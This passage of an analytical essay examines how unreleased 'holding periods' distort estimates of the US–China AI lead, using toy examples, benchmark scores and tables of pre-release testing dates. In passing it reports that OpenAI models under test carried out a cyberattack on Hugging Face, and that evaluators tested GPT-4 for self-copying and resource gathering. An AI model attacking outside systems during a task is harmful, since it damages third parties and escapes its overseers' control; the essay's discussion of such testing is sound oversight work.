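For defenders the answer depends on who might attack and on when the defenders themselves get access. AI Frontiers suggested using the time before a release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms find and fix weaknesses with a model that attackers can't yet use. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets out when such a head start works: the chosen defenders must finish deploying their protection before the attackers obtain a substitute, and before the public release. Suppose Alder gives a bank early access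 on 1 January and the bank worries about criminals who will download Birch's open-weight model. It has eight months. If the attackers work for Birch's government and can use Birch's internal model, it has six. A hospital that has to wait for Alder's general release has four months against the criminals and only two against the government. So the measured lead is the right planning figure for the hospital facing criminals, and for none of the other three cases. (All this assumes that Alder's own safeguards stop attackers from misusing its model after 1 May.)

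Commey also points out that keeping a model private can delay defenders longer than it delays capable attackers. In the baseline, Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to obtain an adequate substitute, and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. The hospital's position shows how this could happen.

scaling01 extended the trend line through the best Chinese models and projected that they would reach Mythos Preview's level around 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it to selected partners on 7 April 2026. The interval is a little over 12 months if counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got an early version. But the trend line is based on Chinese release dates, so if the first Chinese developer to reach that level holds its model for two months before release, its own staff will have the capability in early January, nine months after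 Anthropic's partners did. The forecast is much less certain than these adjustments, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months after the April launch.

### Adding only the leader's hidden months

The true lead is the measured lead plus the leader's holding period minus the follower's. For Alder and Birch this is 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 months. Commentators who know that the leader has unreleased models often add its holding period but don't subtract the follower's, which gives 8 months. That is the time from Alder's internal date to Birch's release.

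Adding only the leader's holding period to the measured lead can produce a larger error than making no correction. The uncorrected lead is off by the difference between the two holding periods, while the corrected lead is off by the follower's whole holding period. The correction therefore helps only when the leader holds its model more than twice as long as the follower does. If the leader holds its model for five months and the follower for one, the correction cuts the error from four months to one, but if they hold for three months and two, it raises the error from one month to two. In the example, where the holding periods are four months and two, the correction replaces an estimate that is two months too low with one that is two months too high.

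*Are Chinese AI models actually catching up?*, a summary of an analysis by Nate B Jones, puts American internal models four to six months ahead of the public ones and concludes that Chinese models are really six to seven months behind. This responds to a fair complaint that people were comparing brand-new Chinese models with American ones that had been out for months. But the corrected figure compares American internal models with released Chinese ones. Together, the two estimates imply a public gap of zero to three months. If Chinese developers hold their models for two months before release, the true lead on these numbers is four to five months. Six to seven would be right only if they released each model the day their staff could use it.

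AI Frontiers made a similar argument without numbers when it called America's hidden models the country's "greatest technological advantage". It described the months that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spend inside their companies, but did not account for models that Chinese companies might be keeping back. An unreleased model gives its owner an advantage over a rival only if the rival has nothing as good in private.

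scaling01 is more careful, at least with the numbers. The article dates Mythos Preview from its April launch rather than from its first internal use in February, partly because the internal dates of the other models are unknown. This keeps the same kind of date on both sides. It then suggests that the more thorough safety testing at American companies, compared with Chinese ones, could add another month to the lead. That is a guess at the difference between two holding periods, which is the right thing to add, although testing is only one of the reasons for holding a model. The imbalance comes in later, when scaling01 imagines that OpenAI and Anthropic had already released GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, and concludes that nobody would then be talking about China catching up. In this imagined world the American companies have released their next models and Moonshot still has only K3. A fair version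 would also release whatever Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai had in private at the time.

AI companies are especially likely to make this mistake when estimating their own leads, because each can see its own unreleased models but only its rivals' released ones. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior US officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek's progress then surprised researchers and officials. If OpenAI had been comparing its internal models with DeepSeek's public ones, its estimate was too high by the length of DeepSeek's holding period, and knowing more about its own models would not have revealed the error.

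### What Chinese developers may be holding

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios in June 2026 that it is "quite possible" the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good," and he called it arrogant to assume that Americans must have the best models. He did not point to any particular model. Still, anyone who adds four to six hidden months for American companies and none for Chinese ones is assuming that Chinese companies release their models without delay, which is a fairly extreme view.

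By the equation, a Chinese company would be level with the leader if its holding period equaled the measured lead plus the leader's holding period. OpenAI's measured lead over K3 is about five months. If OpenAI had held the matching model for two months, Moonshot would need to have had K3 since the middle of December 2025, seven months before announcing it. Yet Moonshot released K2.5 in late January and K2.6 in April, both clearly weaker than K3. A company might do that if K3 were too expensive to serve, or if it wanted to keep K3 for its own research. But Moonshot was competing for users and attention the whole time, so holding back a much better model through two launches would have been strange.

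A hold of a few weeks or a couple of months is much more plausible. It would leave the American lead in place but remove some or all of what a one-sided correction had added. The argument from Moonshot's launches doesn't apply to models that a Chinese company or military laboratory never intends to release, because public releases give no upper limit on how good those models are. Stamos may have had such models in mind too, since he went on to talk about Chinese military hackers.

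## When hidden lags cancel and when they do not

Every developer keeps its models private for some time before release. These delays cancel in a measured lead if the two developers held the matched models for equally long and the analyst states the lead in months. They often don't cancel if the analyst states the lead in points, compares countries instead of companies, or relies on a single pair of releases.

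### Equal holding periods and the time gap

Equal holding periods delay both releases by the same amount, so they don't change the measured lead. Suppose Alder's staff have a capability on 1 January, Birch's staff have it on 1 July, and both companies wait three months before release. The releases fall on 1 April and 1 October, and the measured lead is six months, which is correct. The measured lead would also be six months if both companies waited three years.

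How fast either developer improves makes no difference, because progress beyond the matched level of ability cannot change the dates on which they reached it.

The public learns of the lead late. Someone with access to both companies' models could have worked out the six-month lead on 1 July, while everyone else has to wait until 1 October. By then the gap between the newest private models may have changed.

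The difference between the internal gap and the released gap depends on how quickly the gap is changing. By the trend lines that scaling01 fitted to ECI scores in July 2026, Anthropic gains 25 points a year and Moonshot gains 13.8. Moonshot therefore gains in one month what Anthropic gained in about 0.55 months, so its backward-looking gap grows by about 0.45 months every month. If both companies hold their models for three months, the gap between their internal models is about 1.3 months longer than the gap between their released ones. The published figure is still right for the released models, but it is out of date for the models the companies have now.

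### Equal holding periods and the score gap

On any given date, each developer's public score is lower than its internal score by however much it improved during the holding period. If the leader improves by $g_L$ points a month and the follower by $g_F$, then

$$\text{internal gap} - \text{public gap} = g_L h_L - g_F h_F$$

With equal holding periods, this becomes $(g_L - g_F)\,h$, the difference in growth rates times the lag. It is zero only if both developers improve at the same rate. If they improve by 25 and 13.8 points a year, a three-month lag gives 11.2 × 0.25 = 2.8 points.

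For example, suppose that on 1 July the best released models score 150 at Alder and 140 at Birch, a gap of 10 points. Both companies have had these models since 1 April. Alder has since gained 6.25 points internally and Birch 3.45, so their best internal models score 156.25 and 143.45, which is a gap of 12.8 points. The public sees the gap as it was one holding period (three months) earlier, so the gap looks too small when it is widening and too large when it is narrowing.

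The 2.8-point figure depends heavily on Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates has an ECI of about 161. Without that model, Anthropic's growth rate would fall to 18.1 points a year, and the public gap would be only 1.1 points too small. OpenAI's rate is 14.3 points a year, close enough to Moonshot's that equal lags would cancel almost completely. Z.ai improves faster than OpenAI, at 16.2 points a year, so a three-month lag at both would make OpenAI's lead over Z.ai look about half a point too large.

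An error of 2.8 points would be about a third of the 8-point gap Epoch AI found between open-weight and closed models, but an error of 1.1 points would be hard to notice.

The effects of unequal holding periods on a score gap can cancel, but only by luck. If Anthropic held its models for three months before release and Moonshot for 5.4, both would gain about 6.25 points in that time, and the public score gap would be right. The public time gap would still be 2.4 months too long. When two developers improve at different rates, both measures are right only if neither developer holds its models back.

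Faster progress increases the distortion in score gaps. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that as progress speeds up, the same number of months between internal and public models corresponds to a larger difference in capability. If Anthropic and Moonshot both doubled their growth rates, a three-month lag would cause public scores to understate the gap between them by 5.6 points. The measured time between the two developers reaching the same capability would still be exact.

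### Countries and other groups of developers

A country's public frontier advances as soon as any one of its developers releases something better. The country's effective lag is therefore the time from when its first developer has a capability internally to when any of its developers releases it:

$$H = \min_i (c_i + h_i) - \min_i c_i$$

The first term is the earliest release date in the group, and the second is the earliest internal date. The two dates can belong to different companies.

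Suppose developer A reaches a capability at month 0 and holds it for five months before releasing it, while developer B, in the same country, reaches it at month 2 and holds it for one month. B releases first, at month 3 rather than month 5, so the country's effective lag is three months. The two holding periods also average three months, but this is a coincidence. If A held its model for eleven months, the average would rise to six months and the effective lag would still be three.

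To correct a measured lead between countries, an analyst needs these effective lags rather than any one company's holding period. Suppose developer C, the only one in a second country, has the capability at month 6 and releases it at month 7. The measured lead between the countries is four months. Adding the first country's effective lag of three months and subtracting the second country's lag of one month gives the true lead, six months. Using A's five-month hold in place of the three-month lag would give eight months, and using B's one-month hold would give four.

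If every developer in both countries held its models for the same time, the two countries' effective lags would be equal. Equal average holds do not guarantee this. For example, two American developers might reach a capability on the same day and hold it for one month and five months, while a single Chinese developer holds it for three. The average hold is three months in both countries, but the American effective lag is one month, so the measured American lead is two months too long. A country with several developers close in capability is more likely to have one that releases early.

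Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and decided against general release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found the two models similarly capable of carrying out cyberattacks. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a company network, although the network had no active defences. Willison (2026) noted the important difference that anyone could use GPT-5.5.

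Anthropic's own general release came on 9 June with Fable 5, which Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* describes as a version of Mythos with extra guardrails. Counting from February, Anthropic took about three and a half months to put a model of this class on general sale, but publicly available American models reached roughly the same cyber ability in two months. Without GPT-5.5, the public might have had to wait beyond the release of Fable 5 for that ability, because Fable 5's safeguards block high-risk cyber work.

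The two-month figure is approximate because the February version of Mythos Preview may have been weaker than the one the institute tested, and OpenAI's staff had GPT-5.5 for an unknown time before its release. The models are also only roughly matched. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in six of ten attempts, against three of ten for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. OpenAI's release did not make those additional abilities public, so the lag for them continued.

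### How competition limits a hidden lead

In the example of A and B, the country's effective lag can't exceed three months, even if A never releases its model, because B is two months behind A and holds its own model for one month before releasing it. A close rival that releases its models therefore limits a country's hidden lead without forcing the leading company to release anything.

The limit is weak when one developer is far ahead. If B reached the capability at month 12 instead of month 2, its release at month 13 would usually come too late to affect when A released, and A's own decisions would determine the lag.

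Patel expects a company in that position to release less and less. A public release requires misuse filters, user interfaces, legal work, secure arrangements with cloud partners, and extra training for tasks such as slide design that contribute nothing to AI research, all of which slows work on the next model. The resulting sales may seem minor to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first. This is an argument about incentives, not evidence of how long companies actually hold models back. A close rival that wanted customers could still force the public frontier forward, but if the rival made the same calculation, competition would push both companies to keep their models private.

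Competition also fails to bring about early release when a restriction applies to every developer in the group. In June 2026, after the export controls that took Fable 5 offline, the US government asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source familiar with the matter as saying that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that models of that calibre were getting this treatment. If reaching a capability triggers the restriction, a rival that catches up is also restricted and cannot release the capability early.

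The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group* (2026) reported that OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June for customers the government had approved one by one. Fable 5 was still offline then, so the general public could use neither company's strongest model. The overlap was short. Fortune (2026) reported the end of the restrictions on Fable 5 on 1 July, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July.

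A restriction that delays two companies equally leaves the time gap between them unchanged. But this restriction covered only American developers. Axios reported in June that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, appeared while officials were still debating how to let Anthropic release its models. A restriction on only the leading country lengthens that country's effective lag, so its measured lead is too short.

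### Random differences between releases

A developer holds some models longer than others before release. Problems in testing may delay one model, and a rival's launch may bring another forward. Two developers can therefore have the same average holding period but different holding periods for the particular models an analyst matched.

Suppose Alder and Birch each hold each model for one, three or five months before release, with equal chances and independently of each other, so both average three months. In a single comparison, the measured lead is exactly right only a third of the time. It is off by two months four times in nine and by four months twice in nine. A true lead of four months could look like a tie or an eight-month lead. The average of 25 independent comparisons would typically be off by only about half a month.

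News reports about leads usually rely on a single comparison, the number of months between the release of a Chinese model and the release of the American model it matches. These gaps vary a lot. In data from yaroslavvb, the gap between an open-weight model and the earliest closed model at its level ranges from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3. Epoch AI's estimates for China have an even wider range. Real changes in the lead and errors in the scores must account for part of this variation, and nobody can tell how much comes from holding periods without knowing how long they were.

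Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 covers 148 days, but only a few models ranked first among open-weight models in that time, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6. If Moonshot held K2.5 for unusually long before release, that delay affects every day on which K2.5 was the best open-weight model. Averaging the 148 daily figures therefore gives little more protection against unusual holding periods than averaging a handful of comparisons would.

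Averaging also does not remove a consistent difference in release lags. If one developer usually holds its models two months longer than another before release, averaging a thousand comparisons will give a precise estimate of the lead, but the estimate will still be off by two months.

### Infrequent releases

A capability may have to wait for the next release even if the developer tests every model quickly. Suppose Birch keeps improving a model and its staff always use the latest version. Every six months Birch freezes the current version, tests it for one month and releases it. A capability that appears just before the freeze reaches the public after one month, while one that appears just after the freeze takes almost seven. If capabilities arrive steadily, the average wait is four months.

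Alder also tests for one month but releases every two months, so its capabilities wait two months on average. If Alder is the leader, its measured lead over Birch will be two months too long on average, even though both companies test for the same length of time. The average wait is the testing time plus half the interval between releases.

This extra wait exists only if the internal model improves between releases. If staff get a new model only when a long training run ends, and the company then releases that same model, it has no better model internally. Real developers are probably somewhere in between. After seeing stronger results from the newer version of Mythos Preview, AISI noted that later versions of the same model can change estimates of the frontier without a new model release.

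Infrequent releases also make it harder to find a match, because the follower's model usually falls between two of the leader's, as Kimi K3 did. scaling01 interpolated between the two OpenAI models on either side of K3 and estimated a lead of 5.3 months, almost the same as counting from the older model, which K3 matched more closely. Trend lines through all the leading models gave 6.1 months. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both sides the same way and depend less on any single launch. They also smooth out random differences in holding periods, but a lasting difference shifts a developer's whole line sideways, which changes the estimated lead.

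### The distance between public and internal models

Even when release lags cancel, public models may be far behind developers' internal ones. At Anthropic's estimated growth rate, a three-month lag would leave its public models about 6 points below its internal ones, and an equal lag at Moonshot would not reduce that gap.

Some models may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that employees at both companies fear their unreleased models are too unsafe to release. If both companies kept such models private permanently, the measured lead between their released models could remain accurate while the public frontier fell further behind the private one.

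Patel proposes limiting this distance by barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the model has been publicly available for at least 90 days. The rule would stop companies from using a model for AI research months before the public had it, whichever company was ahead.

Hidden lags cancel under these conditions:

- **Time gap between two developers:** both held the matched models for equally long. Their growth rates do not matter.
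- **Score gap on one date:** both developers gained the same number of points while holding their models. With equal holding periods, this requires equal growth rates.
- **Time gap between countries:** the effective lags are equal, each running from the country's first internal date to its first release.
- **Average of many time gaps:** the average lags are equal, including the wait for the next release, and the comparisons involve many different models.

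## How long developers hold finished models

Correcting a measured lead requires knowing how long each developer held its finished model before release, and developers rarely publish this. For American models, outsiders can work out minimum holding periods from scattered dates. These minimums range from seven days for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to almost four months for OpenAI's o3. Hardly any such dates are available for Chinese models, so the common belief that Chinese developers release their models sooner is an inference.

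### The documented cases

The best evidence is a developer's own statement of when its staff started using a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains one, but such statements are rare. Usually the earliest known date is the day an outside tester received the model. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, has published several of these dates, and others appear in system cards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists them together. Claude Opus 4.6 researched the entries and miclchen spot-checked them, so individual entries could be wrong.

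The table combines the testers' dates, release dates from Epoch AI, and the two companies' announcements. "At least" means staff may have had the model longer.

| Model | Earliest known access | Limited release | General release | What the dates show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | – | 14 March 2023 | About seven months, but OpenAI kept changing the model |
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024, METR | – | 12 September 2024 | At least 9 days |
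| o3 | 20 December 2024, announcement | – | 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days, if the announced model was as good as the released one |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025, METR | – | 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days for the first version METR saw |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025, AISI | – | 29 September 2025 | At least 7 days for the early version AISI saw |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025, AISI | – | 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days |
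| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026, Apollo Research | – | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days for the first version Apollo saw |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, staff | 7 April 2026 | None; Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June 2026 | 42 days to partners, 105 days to a comparable public model |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026, SecureBio | – | 23 April 2026 | At least 21 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No date | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | At least 13 days, plus an unknown time before the preview |
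| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026, internal evaluations | 3 September 2026 | Planned for the following days | At least 27 days to the first customers |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | No date | – | 19 February 2026 | No minimum |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | No date | – | 8 April 2026 | No minimum |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | No date | – | 9 July 2025 | No minimum |

The 105 days for Mythos Preview measure how long the public waited for comparable abilities from Anthropic, not how long the company held one model, since it describes the model behind Fable 5 as new. Even with Fable 5, the public didn't get all of those abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 routes certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

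OpenAI probably held the finished GPT-5.6 Sol for a month or more before its general release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out with the general release, 13 days after the limited preview began. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also mentions "multiple weeks" of looking for weaknesses before the preview, but doesn't date them. METR (2026) had the final version before the preview too, and its report describes that access but doesn't give the start date.

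The first firm date for GPT-6 Astra is 7 August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the results of evaluations from "the past few days". The first organisations got the model on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). So OpenAI had a version of Astra it could test for at least four weeks before any customer had access.

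Google, Meta and xAI disclose much less about how long they hold finished models. A release date alone doesn't show whether a model was held for one day or six months. Google reported that outside testers had a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", which is too vague to use in a correction. Epoch AI's data list xAI's Grok-3 mini as published on 19 February 2025 and released seven weeks later, on 9 April, but don't show whether anyone outside xAI could use an earlier version in the meantime. The same data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a system for mathematical research, as published on 8 May 2026 and unreleased, so its holding period had no end date when Epoch AI compiled the data.

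### Why a tester's date gives only a minimum

A company must have had a model before its release for at least as long as outside testers did. If a tester received a model on 10 July and the public got it on 7 August, the company had it for at least 28 days before release. It may have had it for much longer, since companies don't have to bring in testers on the day their own staff start working with a model.

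Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how far a minimum can fall below the actual wait. If Anthropic had not disclosed the February date, the earliest public sign of access would have been the partner release on 7 April, and the wait until Fable 5 would appear to be 63 days. The actual wait was 105 days, two thirds longer.

Knowing only the minimum time that a developer held a model can still help correct estimates of a rival's lead. GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, and OpenAI released it 58 days after Anthropic's staff got their first version of Mythos Preview. But SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, was already working with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 on 2 April. If those versions were as good at cyberattacks as the released one, OpenAI had reached this level no more than 37 days after Anthropic. The 58-day gap would then overstate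 Anthropic's lead in the abilities that the two models share by at least three weeks.

Testers often get a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through development. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days, for example. The testing period therefore sets a minimum holding period only for abilities the tested checkpoint already had. An ability the developer added a week before launch has a holding period of a week, even if METR was testing an earlier checkpoint a month before.

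Testers can also lose access without any change in how long the company holds its models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI tested Mythos 5 but Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI's dates would therefore give a minimum holding time for Mythos 5 but none for Mythos 5.1.

### GPT-4 and the six months of safety work

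OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) partly supports the common description of GPT-4 as a finished model that OpenAI held back for six months for safety. Training finished in August 2022, and OpenAI spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launching the model in March 2023. One of its reasons was a concern that the launch would speed up the race between AI developers. It recruited forecasters to study this, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration. So at least some of the wait seems to have been deliberate.

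The "iteration" in those months included further training of the model. The report compares an early version, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, with the launch version, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless. OpenAI's work on made-up answers also raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from about 30% to about 60%. The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, but it never had the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged was better at solving problems and could take in more text at once. OpenAI dates its own adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March 2023, four days before release, although it had tested several similar versions before that.

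*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the period before GPT-4's launch as six months of "iterative alignment", with an additional safety reward in the training. On this reading, much of that time went into developing GPT-4 into the model that launched, and most developers need a similar stage even if they have no safety concerns.

How long OpenAI held GPT-4 depends on which ability one asks about, which helps reconcile the two accounts. An ability that a usable early version already had in the autumn of 2022 waited several months for release, while one that only the launch version had may have waited days.

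This matters for the longest lead in Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China, the 14 months before a Chinese model surpassed GPT-4. Epoch AI gave 126 points to the version of GPT-4 released in March 2023. To correct the 14 months, an analyst would have to know when a version inside OpenAI would first have scored 126, which could have been almost any time from August 2022 to March 2023. The analyst would therefore add between a few days and about seven months, then subtract the time the Chinese developer held its own model before release.

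### Testing alongside training

Testing delays a release only if the developer would otherwise have released the model sooner. Suppose a developer needs ten more weeks to finish training, and outsiders test early versions during eight of them. The eight weeks of testing don't delay the release.

OpenAI's testers had snapshots of GPT-4o "at different stages of training" from early March to late June 2024, and OpenAI launched the model on 13 May. Testing therefore lasted about 16 weeks, including some six weeks after the launch. Even the ten weeks before the launch are probably longer than OpenAI held the finished model, since the March snapshots were still in training and may have been a good deal weaker.

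Astra raises a different problem, because OpenAI slowed both its training and its release. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company then paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and afterwards continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026), a spokesperson said the release was late by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of that pause and partly because OpenAI spent extra time on safety.

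The two causes affect a measured lead differently. A pause in training delays when OpenAI's own staff get the next capability. It shortens OpenAI's true lead and its measured lead by the same two weeks, so release dates still measure the lead correctly. Extra testing of a model that already works delays only the release, which makes the measured lead too short. If OpenAI lost two weeks to the pause and three to later testing (the three is invented), the correction would include only the three weeks. OpenAI has not published a split, and there may not be a clean one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that on 18 August some training and evaluation of Astra met the new security rules while a significant number of other workloads were still on hold.

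The episode also shows that it is risky to guess when a model was finished. In mid-July scaling01 wrote that GPT-6 had "presumably finished training", which would mean OpenAI held it for about seven weeks. But OpenAI was still doing at least some training on Astra when it ordered the pause that month.

Even the start of internal use has become harder to date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that a model had to pass before internal use, then a period of restricted access before staff could use Astra models more widely as coding agents. A few researchers may have had Astra for some time before most of their colleagues. The date of wider access is probably the better one for measuring a research lead, because the model then begins to speed up a large part of the company's work. OpenAI has published neither date.

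### From months to days

In April 2025, TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* reported that eight people, OpenAI staff or outside testers, complained of having "just days" to evaluate new models. According to the article, testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some of its worrying abilities only after two months, while some had less than a week with o3. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

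A week of testing is too short if testers need two months to find a dangerous ability. But the testers' complaint about a rushed week in April is weak evidence that OpenAI had started releasing models sooner after building them. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so some version of the model had existed for well over three months by the time they complained. The developer decides when to give testers access, and it can wait until near the end of the holding period.

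Testers of the same model also had different amounts of time with it. OpenAI's system card says METR worked on o3 and o4-mini for 15 days, while METR said three weeks. Both are much longer than "under a week".

The time evaluators get with models before release has varied since then. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told Transformer in *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that OpenAI had given evaluators a lot more access than usual. In early 2026, testing windows were short again for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI had three working days, and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for risks such as deception, declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

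After the attack on Hugging Face, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Testers often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage cap, so a week of access can allow much less than a week of testing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the windows are short because companies give access voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them.

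OpenAI's own testing grew over the same period. It spent more than 700,000 chip-hours on an automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, equivalent to running a thousand chips for about a month. Outside testers could therefore get less time with a model even as the company held it for longer, so the length of their access is a poor measure of the holding period.

Some evaluators want outside testing during training instead of just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a badly misaligned model could do harm while the company is still training it or testing it internally. That is a good argument for earlier access, but earlier access would make testers' dates less useful for measuring leads. If a tester gets a half-trained model in March and the public gets the finished one in June, the developer had the March version's capabilities at least three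 months before release, but it may have had the finished model for less time than that.

### Announcement dates and release dates

Counting from o3's announcement instead of its release lengthens OpenAI's lead over any follower by 3.8 months. Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 later passed o3's ECI of 147.3, and DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of it.

| Follower | ECI | Release | OpenAI's lead, from o3's release | OpenAI's lead, from o3's announcement |
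|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 147.4 | 9 July 2025 | 2.8 months | 6.6 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 1 December 2025 | 7.5 months | 11.4 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 27 January 2026 | 9.4 months | 13.2 months |

Counting from the announcement instead of the release more than doubles OpenAI's lead over xAI and adds about 40% to its lead over Moonshot. In 2025, xAI was less than three months behind OpenAI's best reasoning model if we count from the model's release, but more than six months behind if we count from its announcement.

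The release date is still correct for comparing what customers could buy. The announcement date is more accurate for comparing research, because OpenAI evidently had some version of the model working by then. Like the date a tester got access, it shows only the latest date by which the developer had the model internally. An analyst who uses the announcement date should also check whether the follower announced its model before releasing it. This makes no difference for Grok 4, since Epoch AI gives 9 July for both its publication and its release.

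But the score of 147.3 belongs to the April version, and if the December version was weaker, counting from December dates the score too early. Using the release date avoids that error, which may be why most analysts prefer it, but it dates the score too late by however long the finished version waited for release.

A company can also gain from announcing a model early. Announcing impressive scores costs little compared with serving a model to millions of people, and it can make a rival's release look late. If analysts switched to announcement dates, developers would have a reason to announce models as soon as they had a good benchmark run, which would make the dates less comparable than they are now.

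### What is known about Chinese and open-weight developers

No leading Chinese developer seems to have published a date on which its staff first used a model. Outside testers' dates don't help, because the best-known testers got access to Chinese models the same way the public did. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past evaluations of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a later group of DeepSeek and Qwen models with the note "No company involvement". METR published its report on R1 on 5 March 2025, about six weeks after DeepSeek released the model.

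This makes a fair comparison difficult. If an American model is known to have been held for at least four weeks and a Chinese model has no known minimum, the American company can look slower, even though the only documented difference is that it gave METR early access.

DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025 and V4 Pro the following April. The time between two releases includes the training of the second, so a long gap doesn't necessarily mean the company held back a finished model. V4 Pro could have been ready in February or in the week it came out.

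The eleven days between Kimi K3's launch and the planned release of its weights are little evidence of how long Moonshot held the model. scaling01 had scores from outside evaluators after one day of benchmarking, so people outside Moonshot could already use K3 at launch, though they had to wait to download it. The launch date is better for measuring a lead in capability, while the date of the weights' release is better for assessing the risk of attackers running K3 on their own machines. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Epoch AI lists a publication date of 5 September 2025 and a version released on 24 September, but that gap may only be the time between a preview and a finished version.

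The time between a developer's releases gives a rough upper limit on how long it held the later model, assuming it wouldn't release a model while it had a clearly better one ready. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K2.6 came out 83 days later, so Moonshot would have held K2.6 for less than that. Z.ai's GLM-5 came out 51 days after GLM-4.7, and GLM-5.1 came out 55 days after GLM-5, so Z.ai would have held each for less than two months.

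The assumption can fail, as it did for Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, 51 days after its staff had started using Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.8 in late May. Opus 4.7 has an ECI of 156, while scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview is 161. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would have had nothing much better than Opus 4.7 in April, and we know otherwise only because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic had an unusual reason to hold back Mythos Preview, the model's hacking ability, and nothing suggests that Moonshot had a similar one. The limit of 83 days is plausible for K2.6 but unconfirmed.

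The remaining evidence is opinion. Nathan Lambert, who follows Chinese labs closely, says they release "way faster", but he gave no dates for any model. scaling01's suggestion that American safety testing "could add another month" to the lead is also a guess. Both claims are plausible, since Chinese developers want adoption and seem to do less testing before release. But this is an inference from incentives, and nobody has yet compared how long a Chinese and an American developer held a matched pair of models before release.

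Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on the ECI and came out 8.4 months after it. OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 at least 28 days before release. If that version was as good as the final one, OpenAI's true lead over Moonshot at this level was at least 9.3 months minus the time Moonshot held K2.6 before release. The measured lead is too short if Moonshot held K2.6 for less than 28 days. If Moonshot held it for the full 83 days that its release schedule allows, the true lead could have been as short as 6.6 months. The upper limit is unknown because OpenAI may have had GPT-5 long before METR did.

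## How testing requirements lengthen some developers' lags

A testing rule delays a release only if the required testing ends after the day on which the developer would have released the model anyway. Developers already spend weeks on safety tests and product work, and a government review can often run at the same time. If the review starts on day $s$ and lasts $r$ days, and the developer would otherwise have released the model on day $d$, then

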